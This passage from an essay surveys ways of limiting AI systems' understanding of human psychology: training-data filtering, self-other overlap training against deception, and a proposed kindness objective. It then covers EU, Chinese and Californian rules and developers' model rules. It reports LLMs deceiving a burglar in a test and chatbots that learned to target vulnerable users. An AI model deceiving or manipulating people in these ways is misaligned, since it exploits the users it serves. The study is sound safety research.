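A machine can't easily use knowledge that it never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea on knowledge about biological weapons. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained small LLMs from scratch. When questioned, the filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than unfiltered ones, but they did about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted long attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody included it in the prompt.

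No comparable experiment on human psychology seems to have been published, and it would be much harder. Suppose one document in 10,000 discusses dangerous biology, half of all documents reveal something about how people think, and a filter catches 99 per cent of its targets. Out of a billion documents, it would miss 1,000 on dangerous biology but five million that reveal how people think, and an LLM could still learn plenty from those. Filtering for psychology would also remove nearly half a billion documents, compared with about 100,000 for biology. The developer would lose most novels, letters, interviews and arguments, and the LLM would lose much of what makes it useful in conversation.

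The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found would also matter more for knowledge about people, because every conversation contains evidence about the user, while users rarely paste instructions for a biological weapon into a chat. Even a model trained on no text about fear could detect that the freelancer agrees faster after a warning.

A developer could remove a narrower subject from the training data, such as manuals on sales tactics and research on persuasion. That would have much smaller drawbacks, but it may not achieve much, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that LLMs persuade people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Developers would have to test the filtered model's influence on people directly to find out whether the removal worked.

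Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training machines in computer-generated worlds. The data then contains no people, so there is no need to filter them out. This approach suits a machine that designs turbines better than one that answers letters.

### Blurring the line between self and other

To deceive someone, a machine must track two views of the world, its own and the one it wants the other person to have. Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio try to make the two views harder to separate with a method called self-other overlap. Hewson considers it one of the few proposals for machine altruism that could work at a large scale.

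The researchers write pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are about the LLM itself or somebody else. They then train the LLM to make its internal activity for the two sentences more alike. This reduces the difference between how the LLM represents itself and how it represents others, without removing any knowledge about people.

In the main test, the researchers ask an LLM to imagine that it lives in a house with two rooms, one of which contains something valuable. A burglar called Bob asks which room he should search. In the scenario, the LLM wants to keep the valuable object but also wants to be liked by Bob. The researchers count an answer as deceptive if it sends him to the wrong room. Before the training, the three LLMs tested deceived Bob in most or all cases. Afterwards they did so in a small minority of cases, and their scores on general tests of ability fell little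 or not at all.

The result is striking but has several possible explanations. With only two rooms, an LLM that had become confused about whose wishes it was serving would also send Bob to the right one. Many people would lie to a burglar, so the test may measure a loss of good sense as much as a gain in honesty. General tests of ability also mostly don't require an LLM to help somebody whose beliefs differ from its own. If the LLM completely stopped distinguishing the freelancer's beliefs from its own, it would assume that she knew the real deadline and wouldn't think to tell her. Developers using this method would therefore have to check that the LLM deceives people less in unfamiliar situations and can still recognise their false beliefs.

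The method is also limited against a determined deceiver. It works only on sentences the researchers have thought of, and a more capable LLM might keep the two views separate in another part of its activity.

### Adding concern instead of removing knowledge

Hewson would give machines more theory of mind. He argues that an AI system that doesn't understand that people have thoughts can't be expected to understand that they have values, and that malicious users will easily fool it. But he warns that a system that understood people and wanted power could act kindly to get it. He therefore proposes building in a motive he calls kindness, instead of rewarding the system for behaviour that looks kind.

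His formula tells the machine to choose the action that maximises

Σ over people j of E[ Σ over future times k of γ^(k−t) × R_j(k) ]

R_j(k) is how much person j values what she does at time k, t is the present, and E is the average over what the machine predicts could happen. γ is a number below 1 that makes later times count for less. If γ is 0.9, a benefit of 10 counts as 9 one step from now and about 3.5 ten steps from now. The sum includes every person the machine has information about.

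The machine can't observe R_j, so Hewson has it estimate people's values by assuming they resemble its own. He expects this ability to develop in stages, as he thinks it does in animals and children. The machine would first learn to control its own body and predict its surroundings, then see others' actions as directed at goals, then imitate them, and finally share their feelings and recognise that their beliefs differ from its own.

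A machine with this objective would have a reason to use its knowledge of the freelancer for her benefit, which none of the limits above provides. But the objective depends on the machine being right about what she values. If it assumes she is like itself, it will misread her where she differs, much as non-autistic people misread autistic people. The formula also adds everyone's benefits together. If an action benefits a hundred people by 1 each and harms one person by 60, the total is 40 and the machine goes ahead. Hewson offers his formula as an example and wants people to agree democratically on the final one, so they could add protections for individuals.

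Like the developer of the news app, they would also have to decide whether the machine should score the future by people's present values or by their later ones.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs applies fully to this design. If a programming mistake reversed the sign of Hewson's formula, the machine would use its knowledge of what everybody wanted to prevent them from getting it. The same mistake in a behaviorist genie designing laptop batteries would more likely result in very bad batteries.

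## What laws and developers' rules allow machines to infer about people

The limits on human models described so far are mostly proposals, but governments and AI companies have also written rules for systems that people already use. These rules apply to particular inferences, such as an employee's mood, or to particular uses of them, such as manipulation. They rarely limit a machine's general model of human psychology. As of October 2026, some of the rules forbid companies from inferring how a person feels, while others require it.

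### What the European Union forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned a short list of practices since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the Act the first law anywhere to set such limits.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that influence people below the level of awareness or use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), the first ban does not cover legitimate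 psychological treatment or common, lawful business practices.

Suppose a tax assistant frightens the freelancer with a warning about fines and lists an overpriced adviser first. That is manipulation in the sense used so far, but it may well be legal. Overpaying by €200 is probably not significant harm, and businesses commonly list their preferred product first. The second ban doesn't clearly protect her either, because being easily frightened is not an age, a disability, or a social or economic situation.

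The first ban covers techniques that distort people's behaviour, even if that was not the objective. This matters for chatbots like those Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to target vulnerable users although nobody instructed them to. But a company could argue that a technique nobody chose is not "purposefully" manipulative.

A separate ban covers AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The law firm Freshfields explains that the ban is mainly meant to prevent intrusion and discrimination where one side has power over the other.

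The Commission's guidelines narrow this ban considerably. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), a system counts as emotion recognition only if it works from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, an article in the human-resources magazine HRD, mentions facial expressions, voice patterns and keystrokes, and reports that the ban also protects job applicants and employees on probation. A system that detects sadness in an employee's voice therefore falls under the ban, but one that detects it in the words of her email does not, even though her words may reveal more than her voice.

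The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could decide that it also covers text. Under the guidelines, the exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow, and an employer can't use it to justify general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout.

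### Where companies must look for distress

China requires some companies to make the kind of inference that the EU forbids in workplaces. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes draft rules from December 2025 that targeted addiction and other psychological harm from AI companions and chatbots. It was unclear whether the draft covered only companions or nearly every chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the agencies' concerns.

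California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires less than the Chinese rules. The table compares the main duties under each, using the state news agency Xinhua's summary of the Chinese rules (2026) and the text of SB 243 in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025).

| | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like services that offer sustained emotional interaction | Companion chatbots |
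| What the company must detect | Emotional distress, crises and excessive use | A user expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| What must follow | Intervention in a crisis, and limits on excessive use | A notice that refers the user to a crisis service |

In California, something the user says triggers the duty to refer them. A simple program could catch many explicit statements, though people also express suicidal thoughts indirectly. The Chinese rules push companies towards more mental-state modelling, because detecting distress in general requires a model of how the user feels. Xinhua reports that companies must also give users full control over their personal data and prevent its misuse.

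Neither law requires an elaborate model of dependence. A Chinese company can count the hours a user spends with a companion without knowing why she returns. SB 243 also relies on time, requiring companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. But time is a rough measure of dependence, since a lonely user might rely heavily on ten minutes a day. Article 19 of the Chinese rules also requires companies to give users a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

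A company that looks for distress will also flag some users who are not in distress. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. That may be acceptable if the response is a phone number on the screen, which a user who is fine can ignore, but calling her family would be much harder to justify.

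SB 243 gives outsiders some ways to check what companies do. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027, and people injured by a breach of the law can sue. Operators must also publish their protocol for handling suicidal users. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the reports include the number of crisis referrals but no personal information about users. That number doesn't show how many people in danger a company missed. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California Legislature, would also have required regular audits by an independent third party, but the enacted law doesn't.

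### What developers tell their models

Developers' rules cover far more situations than these laws do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which includes respecting both the letter and the spirit of instructions. It gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. To avoid this, a model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask her when appropriate. This resembles Horvitz's comparison of acting with asking, but without numbers.

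The document also ranks its rules. A model may set aside the lowest-ranking rules, called guidelines, based on the context or the user's history, even if the user hasn't asked it to. For instance, someone who wants it to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. In ChatGPT, personalisation may not override any rule that OpenAI ranks above the guidelines.

OpenAI also commits not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes later changes to how its models are trained. Since October 2025, one of the highest-ranking rules has discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Neither users nor companies that build products on the models can switch this rule off. An update in August 2026 clarified how a model should handle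 false premises, as it would have to if the freelancer asked for help planning around the wrong deadline.

The same notes show that OpenAI has trained its models to infer distress. In October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. By then, ChatGPT was already sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model. The system's inference about a user's state of mind could therefore affect which model answered her, although ChatGPT would tell her which model it was if she asked.

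Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. In the tax example, opening the form without checking what the freelancer wanted would be too literal, and filing a return she had only asked about would be too liberal. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions, to care about their long-term well-being, and not to influence them by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, the constitution treats this as a sign that something has gone wrong. A similar test is whether the influence would still work once she recognised its purpose.

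The two companies differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because judgement adapts better to new situations, though it accepts that this makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic says it keeps a few absolute rules for high-stakes behaviour. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because it doesn't want them to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society. A tester can check fairly easily whether a model obeyed a ranked list of instructions, but whether it read a request "too liberally" is much more a matter of opinion.

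Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the extent that severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold to the public, the company must develop safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable. It calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

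Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to cause harm, so it fits a propaganda campaign better than manipulation that a chatbot learned in training. The company may also consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because releasing one more would then add less risk. This is reasonable for one company's decision, but if every developer argued this way, the weakest safeguards on the market would lower the standard for all of them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

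### Do the models comply?

OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow its rules, the Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested compliance using 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the rules. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. Newer models could be expected to do somewhat better, because OpenAI had changed the rules since it trained the older ones.

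These figures provide little evidence about manipulation. Guo and Wolfe give no separate score for it, and they used fewer than three conversations per point on average. Most were simple, everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model. A model could pass all these tests and still flatter a user whose views it had remembered for months.

The test was also not fully independent. OpenAI's researchers wrote the conversations with help from models such as GPT-5, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own, which scored highest. This doesn't prove that the grading was biased in its favour, and the researchers reviewed every conversation and checked the grading instructions against sample answers that people had labelled. But a grader from the same developer may miss the same problems as the models it grades.

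Anthropic tests Claude against its constitution too. An outsider's online guide, also called *Claude's Constitution*, describes an evaluation that covers seven groups of principles and is meant to show where Claude's behaviour departs from them.

Google DeepMind (2026) tested AI manipulation on people. It randomly assigned participants to an AI system or a comparison group without one, and measured their behaviour and their attitudes before and after. The study measured how well a model's manipulation works separately from how readily the model attempts it. Developers need both measurements because a model that rarely attempts manipulation could still be very good at it when a user requests it.

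### An employee in distress

Suppose Marta works for an insurance company in Germany. Late one evening, she asks her employer's chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and adds, "I can't do this any more." She could mean the spreadsheet, her job or her life.

The European Commission's guidelines place a chatbot outside the EU ban on inferring emotions at work if it considers only an employee's words. It may notice that she seems distressed, ask what she means and give her the number of a crisis line. If she spoke to it instead and it inferred her distress from a tremor in her voice, the ban could apply. Her employer might invoke the safety exception, but that would be difficult for a tool bought to help with spreadsheets.

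It is also unclear whether the ban covers a general-purpose chatbot that incidentally detects a user's mood, since nobody installed it to infer emotions. An LLM might represent Marta's mood internally without mentioning it, and inspectors would struggle to prove this with current probes. They could much more easily check what her employer stores about her and who can see it.

The emotion ban probably wouldn't stop a text-based chatbot from telling Marta's manager that she seemed close to breaking down. The EU's data protection law might, because it strictly limits the use of information about people's health. The ban on manipulation could also apply if her employer had set up the chatbot to exploit her distress and pressure her into unpaid night shifts, and if the harm was significant.

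If Marta worked in Shanghai, China's new rules probably wouldn't apply to her employer's chatbot, because they exempt work assistance. If she typed the same sentence to an AI companion, its provider would have to detect her distress and intervene if she was in crisis. An office assistant that also chatted with her about her feelings every evening would be harder to classify, because Just Security describes the rules as covering services that simulate a person's personality and keep up an emotional interaction, and such an assistant might do both.

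California's SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as operations or customer service. However, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may affect some chatbots that weren't designed purely for social interaction. If it covered Marta's chatbot, the operator would have to use a protocol to determine whether "I can't do this any more" expresses suicidal thoughts and, if so, refer her to a crisis service. The law doesn't forbid referring her either way, and doing so would be safer for the operator.

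The developers' rules would apply in all three places if the chatbot ran on their models. Under OpenAI's rules, it would acknowledge Marta's feelings and avoid encouraging her to rely on it instead of other people. Under Anthropic's, Claude would direct her to emergency help if her life was at risk, even if her employer had restricted it to helping with spreadsheets. Asking her what she meant would be a sensible first step under either set of rules. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation would not apply, since one employee's distress is far below the scale of harm it covers.

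A company that sold the same voice model as a companion in China and as an office assistant in Europe would find the laws hardest to reconcile. The Chinese rules would give it a reason to train the model to recognise distress, while the European ban would give it a reason to stop the model from detecting distress in an employee's voice. The company could convert speech to text first and give the model only the words. But a model that processes sound directly also receives any tremor in the speaker's voice, and the company would have to show that the model did not use it.
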